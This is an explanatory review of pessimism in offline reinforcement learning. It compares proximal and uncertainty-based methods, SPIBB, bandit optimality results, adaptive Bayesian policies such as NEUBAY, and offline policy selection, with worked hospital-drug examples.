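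TD3+BC (written earlier as TD3BC) constrains the policy by adding an imitation term to the loss of an online algorithm (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025, *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*). The combined loss rewards high estimated value and penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes this as implicit pessimism. The method is proximal in spirit, but its penalty affects only the choice of action, whereas Buckman and colleagues' penalty also lowers the values of earlier states. Squared distance can also favour an action that nobody took. If doctors gave doses of 10 and 20 equally often, the imitation term is smallest at 15.

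Implicit Q-learning avoids querying unseen actions by estimating a state's value from recorded actions alone, using a regression that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If two equally common actions are worth 4 and 8, and underestimates count nine times as much, the estimate is 7.6, close to the value of the better action. The policy then imitates the records but gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated advantage. The method came out in 2021, after Buckman and colleagues' classification, and partly fits it because the recorded frequencies continue to matter however much data there are. With a weight of exp(Q), an action worth 8 that makes up 1 percent of the records would get only about 36 percent of the policy's choices when the alternative is worth 4.

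### The MinAtar experiments

In 2020, Buckman and colleagues also tested neural networks on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Each dataset had 500,000 transitions, and the behaviour policy ranged from near-optimal to random. They compared imitation, a naive method and a proximal method, with three trials of each. A separate network learned to predict the recorded actions, and its predictions gave the frequencies for the penalty.

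As on the grid, the naive method did well only with varied data, and imitation did well only with a good behaviour policy. The proximal method matched good behaviour policies and improved somewhat on more exploratory ones. In Freeway, however, it barely improved on imitation, even though the naive method was close to optimal on some of the mixed datasets.

These experiments tested only proximal pessimistic methods, because the researchers had no neural uncertainty function that met their definition. The results support pessimism over naive learning, but they can't show whether measuring uncertainty works better than staying close to the recorded behaviour. The paper compared those two approaches directly only in the gridworld.

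### Did uncertainty estimates make proximal methods obsolete?

Buckman and colleagues predicted that better neural uncertainty estimates would dramatically improve results and make proximal methods obsolete. Jackson and colleagues ran the most controlled test of this so far. They rewrote ten algorithms in a consistent style and compared them on nine datasets covering walking robots, a robot hand, a kitchen and mazes. For each algorithm, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn from the ranges in its original paper. They then simulated choosing among eight of these policies with a limited number of trial runs.

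No algorithm did well everywhere. The two strongest overall were ReBRAC, which was best on five datasets for at least some number of trial runs, and implicit Q-learning, which was best on four. ReBRAC is a 2023 successor to TD3+BC that also subtracts the imitation penalty from its value targets, which makes it closer to Buckman and colleagues' equation. It also uses the smaller of two value estimates, which adds a little ensemble pessimism. Outside the walking tasks, MOPO and MOReL, the uncertainty-penalised methods that learn a model, never ranked above sixth and did worse than plain imitation.

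Jackson and colleagues separately checked their code by running the algorithms on 15 datasets from three simulated robots. The table shows the algorithms' average scores for each type of data. SAC-N and EDAC are the value ensembles described earlier.

| Recorded behaviour | ReBRAC | TD3+BC | Implicit Q-learning | Conservative Q-learning | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 109 | 106 | 105 | 2 | 65 | 29 |
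| Expert and mediocre | 108 | 103 | 104 | 56 | 103 | 109 |
| Mediocre | 84 | 65 | 66 | 53 | 76 | 76 |
| Varied, from training a mediocre policy | 72 | 58 | 67 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Random | 14 | 7 | 8 | 21 | 25 | 14 |
| All 15 datasets | 77 | 68 | 70 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

The ensembles did best on varied data, where Buckman and colleagues' theory predicts an advantage for uncertainty-aware methods. They did badly on purely expert data, where copying the records is safe. Conservative Q-learning showed the same pattern, although Buckman and colleagues put it in the proximal family.

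In newer results, the two approaches score closer together, and some results favour uncertainty estimates. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) compares three penalties based on random network distillation, the novelty measure described earlier, with methods that use no uncertainty estimate. On simulated walking and running tasks, the uncertainty penalties averaged 82.5, 85.9 and 87.8, while ReBRAC averaged 81.4, conservative Q-learning 73.6 and implicit Q-learning 72.9. The paper's own method scored highest on these tasks but did not come first on the AntMaze tasks. Conservative Q-learning scored much higher here than in Jackson and colleagues' check, which suggests that implementation and choice of datasets matter about as much as the type of penalty. *UNIQ* (2026), which proposes an uncertainty-based method, acknowledges that a carefully tuned ReBRAC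 with two value networks can match or exceed EDAC.

The forecast has therefore not come true, but it depended on a principled uncertainty function for neural networks, which researchers do not yet have. They are still developing proximal methods. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), for example, keeps the imitation penalty on the policy, drops the one on value targets, and uses a more flexible policy model.

Other methods stay close to the recorded behaviour and also use an uncertainty estimate. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) leaves ReBRAC's imitation penalties unchanged but makes the weight on estimated value depend on uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues trained ReBRAC on experience from MOPO's learned model. This combination beat the other model-based methods on six of nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three.

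### Copying the behaviour policy only where data are scarce

Another way to combine them is to follow the behaviour policy only where uncertainty is high. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) calls this approach SPIBB. The learner must know the behaviour policy, which serves as the baseline. The user sets a threshold, and the learner copies the baseline's probability for any state-action pair recorded fewer times than the threshold. In each state, it gives the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

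Suppose doctors give four drugs in these proportions, and only A and B have enough records:

| Drug | Enough records? | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 7 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| B | Yes | 8 | 30% | 80% | 85% |
| C | No | 9 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| D | No | 3 | 5% | 5% | 0% |

The relaxed version may give a poorly recorded action less probability than the baseline does, but never more. It can therefore drop D, though it loses the formal guarantee.

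Buckman and colleagues list SPIBB among the proximal methods, but their main objection to those methods does not apply to it, because SPIBB stops constraining state-action pairs once they pass the threshold. More pairs pass as records accumulate, and with enough data on every pair, SPIBB chooses the policy with the highest estimated value.

It guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy's return is not much lower than the baseline's. The permitted loss shrinks as the threshold rises, but thresholds used in practice are far too low for the guarantee to be useful. For the 25-square grid in the experiments, with a threshold of 10, γ = 0.95 and 95 percent confidence, the theorem permits a loss of about 180 minus the estimated improvement, even though no return on that grid exceeds 1.

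The experiments are more encouraging. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and measured the average return over all runs and over the worst 1 percent. They compared SPIBB with RaMDP, which subtracts a count-based penalty from rewards. RaMDP did very well on average with a coefficient of 0.003. At 0.002 or below it behaved like a naive method, and at 0.004 or above its policy stayed in the well-recorded centre of the grid without heading for the goal. Even at 0.003, its worst runs on small datasets did worse than the baseline, while the relaxed version of SPIBB stayed above it.

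In randomly generated tasks with a poor baseline, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets, and both RaMDP and the naive method did better. When the baseline was very good, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in their worst runs.

### The same uncertainty estimates under two decision rules

Brandfonbrener and colleagues extended SPIBB to neural networks and compared it with an uncertainty penalty that used the same estimates. Their algorithm, deep-SPIBB, replaces the threshold with a budget, an idea from *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019). In each state, the learner picks the action probabilities with the highest estimated value, subject to

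Σ u(s, a) · | π(a | s) − β(a | s) | ≤ ε

where β is the estimated behaviour policy. Suppose the usual drug has an uncertainty of 0.1, an alternative has 0.2, and ε is 0.06. The learner can move 20 percentage points of probability to the alternative, since 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.06. With four times as many records, both uncertainties would halve and it could move 40 points. A new drug with an uncertainty of 2.9 could receive only 2 points.

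They trained an ensemble to predict the outputs of a random function and used the members' disagreement as the uncertainty of a state, u(s). They then set the uncertainty of a state-action pair to u(s, a) = u(s)/√β(a | s). If u(s) is proportional to 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the state's count, this gives the usual count-based uncertainty for the pair.

The competing rule, pessimism, subtracts α · u(s, a) from the training target of each recorded pair. At its most cautious setting, ε = 0, deep-SPIBB copies the behaviour policy. Pessimism is most cautious when α is very large, but the rewards then become irrelevant and the learner looks for the policy with the lowest estimated uncertainty, much as RaMDP did in the centre of the grid. If the estimate is wrongly low somewhere, a larger α makes the learner more likely to exploit the error.

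The experiments compared both rules with imitation, BCQ and conservative Q-learning on two simple tasks. Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, has only a few state variables, while Catch uses small images. Each task had five kinds of dataset, with ten datasets of each kind. The experiments also used 1 percent samples of standard Atari datasets, with three samples per game. All methods used the same behaviour and uncertainty estimates, and each was tuned over four settings.

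| Task | Deep-SPIBB and pessimism | Deep-SPIBB and methods without uncertainty estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Deep-SPIBB ahead | Deep-SPIBB far ahead |
| Catch | Deep-SPIBB far ahead | About equal |
| Atari | Deep-SPIBB at two to four times imitation's score, pessimism below imitation | Slightly above BCQ, about equal to conservative Q-learning |

The Cartpole and Catch results come from a version of deep-SPIBB with separate budgets for training and for the final policy. This version beat pessimism on all ten kinds of dataset, while the version with a single budget beat it on nine. A small training budget and a larger final one usually worked best, perhaps because a small budget keeps errors in poorly known values from spreading during training.

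The study shows that changing the decision rule can greatly affect results even when the uncertainty estimates stay the same. But it tests a weak form of pessimism, because the penalty is applied only to the targets of recorded state-action pairs and doesn't directly lower the value of actions never recorded in a state. Deep-SPIBB's budget, by contrast, covers every action. Some of the ensemble methods described earlier also penalise unrecorded actions, and Chenreddy and Delage's penalty came close to or exceeded the performance of conservative Q-learning on Atari games. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that earlier SPIBB studies had found that a count-based penalty could do as well as the budget rule when the uncertainty estimates were good and the coefficient was carefully tuned.

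A further test on the Atari game Seaquest suggests that uncertainty about states contributed little there. Deep-SPIBB did much better with the combined formula than with an ensemble that estimated the uncertainty of state-action pairs directly. But it also beat the ensemble version when it used 1/√β(a | s) instead of the formula, which means it used only the recorded action frequencies. Much of deep-SPIBB's advantage over pessimism on Atari may therefore come from staying close to the recorded behaviour.

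## Is pessimism the right way to act on estimated uncertainty?

Deep-SPIBB and the uncertainty penalty are both cautious ways to use the same estimates. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, examined whether caution has any advantage over the alternatives. They studied bandits, which are tasks with a single state, such as the thousand-action example. Each of k actions has a fixed number of recorded trials, its true mean reward lies between 0 and 1, and the learner makes one final choice. The rules they compared pick the action with the highest value of

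sample mean − α · mᵢ, with mᵢ = √( 2 · ln(k/δ) / nᵢ )

where nᵢ is the number of trials of action i, and mᵢ is its margin of error. The rule is pessimistic when the pessimism coefficient α is 1, naive when it is 0, and optimistic when it is −1.

### Nearly equal worst cases

Some uncertainty is unavoidable whichever rule the learner uses. If the least-recorded action has n_min trials, then for every rule there are true means that make its expected loss at least a constant times 1/√n_min. Xiao and colleagues also prove that, for a suitable δ, every rule with α between −1 and 1 keeps its expected loss below

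12 · √( ln(k/δ) / n_min )

The upper and lower bounds match up to a logarithmic factor, so pessimistic, naive and optimistic rules are all minimax optimal up to that factor.

For example, suppose action A has a million trials and action B has 100, with rewards that vary around their means with a standard deviation of 1. With δ = 0.05, the margins are 0.003 for A and 0.27 for B. The pessimistic rule picks B only if its sample mean is about 0.27 higher than A's, while the optimistic rule picks B unless its sample mean is about 0.27 lower. The expected losses are:

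| Rule | B is better by 0.2 | B is worse by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.15 | below 0.000001 |
| Naive | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Optimistic | below 0.000001 | 0.15 |

The pessimistic and optimistic rules make symmetric mistakes, so their worst cases are equally bad. The largest expected loss, over all possible differences between A and B, is about 0.15 for each of them and 0.017 for the naive rule. The theorem does not show this ninefold difference because its logarithmic factor is too loose.

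### Which data favour which rule

More detailed bounds show when each rule does well. Let Δᵢ be the amount by which action i falls short of the best action, and let Mᵢ be the largest margin among the actions worse than i. Apart from a small added term δ, the expected loss is at most the smallest value, over all actions i, of

| Rule | Bound for action i |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Δᵢ + 2mᵢ |
| Naive | Δᵢ + mᵢ + Mᵢ |
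| Optimistic | Δᵢ + 2Mᵢ |

The pessimistic bound has the same form as Buckman and colleagues' bound with α = 1. It is small if the data cover one good action well. The optimistic bound is small if the data cover every action worse than some good one, even if the good one has hardly any records. The naive bound is small only if both conditions hold. It is the average of the other two, so it is never smaller than both.

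Suppose four drugs succeed 80, 70, 30 and 20 percent of the time. The hospital has 10,000 records of some drugs and one record of each of the others. The table shows the expected loss in success rate, with ties broken at random.

| Drugs with 10,000 records | Pessimistic | Naive | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two good ones | 0 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| The two bad ones | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

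In the second row, the pessimist chooses the 30 percent drug because its success rate is well established. The optimist has learned that neither well-recorded drug is good, so it tries one of the other drugs. All three rules do well in the third row.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the pattern in the second row is rare when there are many actions. They imagine choosing m of the k actions at random, giving those unlimited records and giving the rest one each. The pessimistic bound is then smaller than the optimistic one with probability at least

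1 − m! · (k − m)! / k!

With two of four drugs well recorded, this is 5/6, because only one of the six possible pairs consists of the two worst drugs. It rises to 251/252 with five of ten and falls to 1/2 with one of two.

This argument compares bounds, but simulations gave the same pattern for actual losses. Pessimism and optimism each had the lower loss in half of the two-action problems, and pessimism's share approached 100 percent as the number of actions grew. The argument also assumes that good and bad actions are equally likely to be well recorded. Competent doctors would record good treatments more often, which favours pessimism further. The records of a hospital that has only used outdated treatments would resemble the second row.

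### No rule is best on every problem

A rule could still be the best choice if it came close to the lowest achievable loss on every problem. Researchers have found algorithms with a similar property for online bandits, where the learner collects its own data, but Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline rule has it. Their benchmark for each problem is the lowest loss of any rule whose worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. For every rule, there are problems on which its loss exceeds this benchmark by an arbitrarily large factor as the data grow.

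The proof uses two mirrored problems like those with A and B. A rule that leans towards one action does extremely well if that action is better, but no single rule can do that well on both problems. With one choice of the constant, the theorem shows that the ratio is at least 15 when the less-recorded action has 100 trials, and at least about 9 × 10^10 when it has 10,000.

These ratios can be enormous even when the naive rule's loss is too small to matter in practice. In the problems that the proof constructs, the two actions differ by at least 0.5, so with 10,000 trials of the less-recorded action, the rule picks the wrong one with a probability below 10^−500. The four drugs better illustrate why the choice of rule matters, because the losses there are large.

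### The criterion that favours pessimism

Xiao and colleagues distinguish the rules by dividing each rule's loss by a measure of the problem's difficulty. This measure is the error a good estimator would make in estimating the best action's value, even when the best action is known. By this criterion, pessimism is optimal up to a factor of √(ln n), where n is the total number of trials. For the naive and optimistic rules, there are sequences of datasets on which the ratio of loss to difficulty grows without limit, even after allowing for that factor.

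In their optimality result for pessimistic value iteration, Jin and colleagues similarly divide the suboptimality by the sum of b along the best policy's path. For an action with n trials, b is about 1/√n, which is 0.001 for A and 0.1 for B. If B is better by 0.2, the pessimist's loss of 0.15 becomes 1.5 after the division. If A is better by 0.2, the optimist's loss of 0.15 becomes 150, and the naive rule's loss of 0.005 becomes about 5. The pessimist and the optimist had equal worst cases before the division, but the pessimist's is now a hundred times smaller than the optimist's.

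The two optimality results are therefore compatible. Pessimism is the best rule if a loss counts for less when the data contain little information about the best action. Xiao and colleagues present this result to characterise what pessimism achieves, and it does not show that everyone should weigh losses this way. For example, patients who miss out on a better drug lose just as much whether the hospital had many records of it or few.

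### Policies that learn while they act

So far the learner has committed to a choice before acting. If it acts repeatedly, it can also respond to what happens, just as a driver who tries an unfamiliar side street can turn back if it is blocked. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that offline learners should be trained to respond in this way. Training still uses only the fixed dataset, but the policy can base each action on everything it has seen since the episode began.

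Their approach is Bayesian. A prior belief about environments, combined with the dataset D, gives a posterior distribution P(M | D) over the environments M that could be the real one. The learner looks for the policy π with the highest average return:

maximise E[ return of π in M ], with M drawn from P(M | D)

This is equivalent to a game in which someone draws an environment from the posterior at the start of each episode and doesn't tell the agent which one. Ghosh and colleagues call the game an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent can't see the whole state. Here the hidden part is which environment was drawn.

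In an ordinary Markov decision process, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. This is no longer true when the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and loses 1 for every step until it leaves. The exit is n steps away, either to the right or to the left with equal probability, and no recorded trajectory reached either end. An adaptive agent walks n steps right and, if it finds no exit, 2n steps left. Its average return is −2n. An agent that considers only its current position can't remember that it has already checked the right-hand end. Ghosh and colleagues prove that its average return is at most −n²/2, however it chooses its action probabilities. With n = 100, the adaptive agent averages −200, while the other agent averages −5,000 at best.

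Subtracting uncertainty wouldn't help the second agent, because both directions are equally uncertain. What it lacks is a belief that changes during the episode. Ghosh and colleagues show that an optimal policy needs only the current state and the relative belief in each environment,

b(M) = P(M | history, D) / P(M | D)

which measures how much more or less plausible M has become since the episode began.

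The algorithm, APE-V, approximates the posterior with an ensemble of value networks. It starts each episode with equal weights on all the networks. After each step, it multiplies each network's weight by exp(−error²), where the error measures how badly the network's value estimates fit the observed reward and next state. If one of two networks has an error of 1 and the other has none, their weights change from 50:50 to about 27:73. During training, the policy receives many different sets of weights as input and learns to act well for each.

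On unseen image-based mazes, APE-V solved 31 percent after training on data from 200 mazes, compared with 23 percent for a conservative ensemble. With 1,000 training mazes, they solved 79 and 75 percent, each with an uncertainty of about 4 points. On D4RL's simulated robot tasks, APE-V improved slightly on SAC-N. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the D4RL datasets seldom leave several distinct strategies to choose between. The D4RL version of APE-V also trained its value networks with SAC-N, so it kept some pessimism.

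### The unseen arm

Ni and colleagues, who developed the NEUBAY algorithm, use a two-armed bandit to illustrate the benefit of adaptation. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the dataset contains only pulls of this arm. The other arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability p. At test time, the agent chooses an arm 100 times and sees the result each time.

A sufficiently pessimistic agent always chooses the recorded arm and earns 0.5 per step. Suppose the prior for p is uniform between 0 and 1. The unseen arm also pays 0.5 on average, so a policy that can't adapt gains nothing by switching to it or mixing the two. Averaging over environments is no better than pessimism in this case unless the policy can respond to results. An agent that learned the better arm at once would average

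½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.625

because p is below 0.5 half of the time and averages 0.75 otherwise.

A real agent has to spend some steps finding out how good the unseen arm is. One simple rule is to try the arm ten times and keep it only if it gives a reward at least six times. This rule averages about 0.60 per step over the prior, which is most of the possible gain. If p is 0.2, it averages about 0.47, slightly less than the pessimist. If p is 0.8, it averages about 0.79. The agent can abandon a bad arm after ten steps, which limits the loss, and keep using a good one for the other ninety.

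In their experiment, Ni and colleagues replaced the uniform prior with an ensemble of reward models. The models' predictions differed about ten times as much for the unseen arm as for the recorded one. With a large uncertainty penalty, the agent never tried the unseen arm. Without a penalty, it explored, lost a little when p was below 0.5 and gained much more when p was high.

The result depends on the prior, since the data contain nothing about the unseen arm. If untested arms never gave a reward above 0.5, exploring them could only reduce reward. In the experiment, the ensemble's predictions for the unseen arm came from its random starting weights and how the networks extrapolate, neither of which is evidence about how good untested actions tend to be.

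### NEUBAY on larger tasks

NEUBAY applies the same idea to robot control. It trains 100 models of the environment and gives each equal posterior probability. For each imagined trajectory, it draws one model and uses it throughout, so that the policy can learn to recognise which environment it is in. The policy's memory can cover a whole episode, and NEUBAY does not penalise uncertainty.

Removing the penalty brings back the overestimation that pessimism was meant to prevent. Ni and colleagues counter this by making imagined trajectories longer. A training target is the imagined rewards for H steps plus γ^H times a value network's estimate of the rewards after that. If that estimate is 50 too high and γ = 0.99, the error raises the target by about 48 when H is 5, 26 when H is 64 and 0.3 when H is 512. Longer trajectories rely less on the value network and more on the environment model, so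 errors in the model matter more.

NEUBAY ends a trajectory when disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. It then uses the value network's estimate, whereas MOReL assigns the lowest possible reward, so NEUBAY does not treat uncertain actions as bad.

Its imagined trajectories were typically 64 to 512 steps long. Lowering the threshold so that 10 percent of recorded pairs exceeded it made trajectories shorter and value estimates far too high. The average score on the 12 D4RL walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

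Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It had the highest average score on 7, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. The best conservative methods did better on average. For the robot hand and AntMaze, the comparison is with the best method that learns an environment model.

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
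| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Results depended on the type of data:

| Type of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Based on the bandit example, one would expect an advantage on low-quality data, where good actions are likely to be missing. On narrow data, the models have little to learn from, and their disagreement may be a poor substitute for a posterior. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, as is usual for these benchmarks.

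Adding back a small penalty left the D4RL average almost unchanged, while the largest penalty lowered it to 57.4. Heavy penalties lowered scores most on low-quality data. On one Hopper dataset of mediocre behaviour, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

Ni and colleagues also replaced the policy with one that uses only the current state. This lowered the D4RL average from 80.1 to 75.8 but raised the NeoRL average from 64.7 to 66.8. On the four AntMaze datasets where NEUBAY scored above zero, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3. Adaptation evidently matters in the mazes, but on the walking and running tasks much of NEUBAY's performance seems to come from its long trajectories. So the benchmark results are weaker evidence for adaptation than the bandit is.

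### Why one number per action is not enough

Planning an adaptive policy requires estimating what the result of one action would imply about others, as well as the uncertainty for each state and action. Suppose a hospital can treat one patient a day for ten days. A known drug works 60 percent of the time. Two new drugs, X and Y, each either always work or never work, with equal probability, so both have an estimated success rate of 50 percent and the same uncertainty. The best plan is to try X first and keep using it if it works. If it fails, the best next choice depends on what that failure implies about Y.

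| Belief about X and Y | If X fails | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one works | Use Y | 9.5 |
| Both work or neither does | Use the known drug | 7.7 |
| Unrelated | Try Y, then the known drug if Y fails | 8.45 |

A pessimist would use the known drug throughout and expect 6 successes. The separate estimates and uncertainties are identical in all three rows, so no rule that uses only those numbers can choose the right plan in every row. The learner needs a joint belief, which assigns probabilities to whole environments.

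An experiment by Ghosh and colleagues shows how pointwise uncertainty can fail in practice. An agent had 50 steps to leave a room through the one unlocked door out of four. A photograph indicated which door was unlocked, but the agent sometimes misread it. The agent with a conservative ensemble often stood still. To see why, suppose one network assigns a value of 10 to moving right and 2 to moving up, a second network reverses these values, and both assign 5 to staying put. The mean minus one standard deviation is 2 for either move and 5 for staying, so the agent stays. An adaptive agent could try one door and, after finding it locked, put more weight on the other network. APE-V, which adapts in this way, often succeeded even when only one of its five networks had read the photograph correctly.

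Estimation and decision making can still be separated, but the estimator has to supply a posterior over environments instead of a bound for each pair. An ensemble of models can approximate this posterior, since each member describes a whole environment, but reducing the ensemble to a standard deviation for each pair loses the relationships between pairs. Given the posterior, the decision rule can average over it, as NEUBAY does, or be more cautious. Lin and colleagues' PhyB also starts with a belief over whole models, but loses some of the relationships between pairs because it picks the worst cases separately for each pair. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that Bayesian methods typically reintroduce pessimism when they optimise the policy, and argues that this limits their ability to adapt.

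A posterior has to be more accurate than an uncertainty function. An uncertainty function that is too large is still valid and only makes a pessimistic agent more cautious. A posterior that is too wide can make an agent waste time on hopeless actions, while one that is too narrow can stop it from trying good ones. Buckman and colleagues' bound also holds with high probability in the true environment, whatever that environment is, whereas a Bayes-optimal policy has the best average return over environments drawn from the posterior, and that average may not predict its return in the true environment well.

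### When a failure is costly or comes too late

Exploration helped in the bandit because the agent lost only a little reward from a bad result and had time to use what it learned. Under a uniform prior, trying the unseen arm gains nothing with one choice left and about 0.08 in total with two. Exploring also gains nothing for a doctor choosing a single operation for a patient, or for a hospital whose results arrive only after it has treated everyone. The same is true of a policy that can't remember earlier results, however many choices remain.

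A single failure can also be too harmful to learn from. Over 100 steps, the ten-trial rule earns about 60, compared with the pessimist's 50. Suppose the first use of the unseen arm might end the task with a reward of −100. Exploring still has the higher average return if the probability of this is below about 6 percent. A hospital might still reject a 5 percent risk of death, which would mean the reward should count death as a much greater loss.

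Changing the reward only partly solves the problem, because the learner also needs the probability of disaster. If no record contains the dangerous action, that probability comes from the prior, and an ensemble trained on safe outcomes may put it near zero. A pessimistic learner can avoid the action without estimating the probability, provided its uncertainty estimate for that action is high. Xiao and colleagues also cite a decision-theoretic argument for pessimism by Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), who showed that people whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including an aversion to unknown odds, rank options by their worst expected outcome over a set of possible probabilities.

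Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical. In a later position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ni, Jain and colleagues limit the case against conservatism to policies that will keep improving after deployment. They argue that if offline training makes a policy very unlikely to try an uncertain action, the policy may never learn from later experience that the action was good. They accept that some conservatism may still be necessary, and that an adaptive policy can be risk-averse.

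It is unclear how much caution such a policy should retain, partly because offline benchmarks rarely measure whether policies improve with experience. Ni, Jain and colleagues propose scoring a policy by its total return over several consecutive episodes in the same environment, with its memory kept between episodes. Under this measure, exploring early could lower the first episode's return but still raise the score if it led to better choices later.

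## How are the degree of pessimism and the final policy chosen without trials?

Lu and colleagues found that the best value for a pessimism coefficient can differ greatly between datasets. Buckman and colleagues point out that tuning the coefficient means running each resulting policy in the environment, which gives the learner information that the fixed-dataset setting forbids.

Most researchers still tune the degree of pessimism by running the learned policies in the environment. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) observe in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that most offline papers report results for whichever settings did best there. The developers of conservative Q-learning, for example, started from online algorithms already tuned for the same tasks, then chose the step size by running the learned policies. A hospital with 20 candidate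 policies would have to choose among them using only its records.

### A second choice under uncertainty

Offline policy selection means using only recorded data to choose among policies trained with different algorithms or coefficients. Picking the policy with the highest estimated return brings back the optimizer's curse, which is most harmful when some estimates are much less reliable than others.

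The pessimism coefficient α cannot be chosen by comparing the learner's own scores. Raising α never raises any policy's score, so comparing the top scores would favour α = 0. If the hospital instead rescored every candidate with a coefficient of 1, using the same estimates and uncertainties, the policy trained with α = 1 would score highest, because training already chose it as the policy with the highest such score. Selection can add information only if it uses fresh records or a different estimator, so analysts often hold back part of the dataset for it.

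It helps that this step compares only a few candidates, while training has to choose among far more policies. Hoeffding margins that hold for 20 policies at once are only about a third wider than the margin for one. But the held-back records come from the same behaviour policy as the rest, so they cover the candidates' actions no better.

### Estimating returns from other policies' records

Importance weighting, a classic method of off-policy evaluation, gives more weight to recorded decisions that the candidate would make more often than the behaviour policy did. For a task with one decision, the estimate is the average over all records of

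π(a | s) / β(a | s) · r

where π is the candidate and β the behaviour policy. The estimate is correct on average if the hospital knows β and the doctors sometimes took every action that the candidate would take. With several decisions, the ratios multiply. If doctors tossed a coin at each of 20 steps, a candidate with one fixed choice per step would agree with about one recorded patient in a million, and that patient's outcome would count a million times.

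Fitted Q evaluation avoids these huge weights. It repeats the Bellman update by regression, using the action that the candidate policy would take in the next state. Model-based evaluation runs the candidate in a learned model of the environment. Both methods can be used to tune the learner's settings, but they also have settings of their own to tune, such as network size and learning rate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*.

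The estimates can also be poor. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues trained 90 policies on Atari data with conservative Q-learning, varying the training length and degree of pessimism. Fitted Q evaluation ranked them badly, even though the datasets were ordinary benchmarks, not designed to be difficult.

Subtracting uncertainty from the estimated values of candidate policies can reverse their ranking. Suppose doctors gave each of 1,000 patients one of two drugs at random, with a 98 percent chance of the usual drug. Of the 980 patients who got the usual drug, 686 recovered, and of the 20 who got the new drug, 16 did. One candidate policy always gives the usual drug and the other always gives the new one. Under importance weighting, each recovery on the usual drug counts as 1/0.98 for the first policy, and each recovery on the new drug counts as 1/0.02 = 50 for the second.

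| | Usual drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated recovery rate | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Standard error | 0.015 | 0.20 |
| Estimate minus two standard errors | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Hoeffding lower bound (95%) | 0.66 | −1.14 |
| Betting lower bound (95%) | 0.64 | 0.27 |

The new drug has the higher estimate, but a rule that picks the highest lower confidence bound chooses the usual one. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the largest possible weighted reward, which is 50 for the new drug, so that bound is uninformative. (With such simple candidates, a hospital could just compare the two groups of patients. Importance weighting becomes useful when a candidate's choice depends on the patient.)

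### Lower bounds from betting

The last row of the table comes from a method in Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*. To test the claim that a candidate's true value is ν, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and bets a fraction b of her wealth on each record. A record with weighted reward Y multiplies her wealth by

1 − b + b · Y / ν

If the claim is true, this factor averages 1, so she cannot expect to make money, and the chance that her wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the true value is higher than ν, a well-chosen bet tends to make money. Suppose the claim is 0.5, she always bets half her wealth, and every weighted reward is 1. Her wealth grows by half with each record and reaches 25.6 after eight, which is above 20 and so rejects 0.5 with 95 percent confidence. The lower bound is the smallest value that the test does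 not reject.

The method, PUB, does not require anyone to choose b. Having nothing to tune is an advantage in a selection method, because tuning it would require another selection method. PUB divides the starting wealth among all fractions, which leaves the gambler with at least 1/√(π(n + 1)) of what the best fixed fraction would have earned on the same n records (π here is 3.14…). For 10,000 records, that means dividing by at most about 177, a small reduction when wealth grows exponentially. The table uses a simpler version from the paper's experiments, which divides the best fixed fraction's wealth by exactly √(π(n + 1)).

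The candidate with the highest PUB bound falls short of the best candidate by at most the larger of

√( 48 · V · F / n ) and 12 · v · F / n, with F = ln √(π(n + 1)) + 2 · ln(K/δ)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. V is the variance of the best candidate's weighted rewards, v is its true value, and K is the number of candidates. As in the pessimistic guarantees for learning, a badly covered candidate does not loosen the bound unless it is the best one. With 48 candidates, 10,000 records, V = 1 and δ = 0.05, the permitted loss is 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. A million records reduce it to 0.03.

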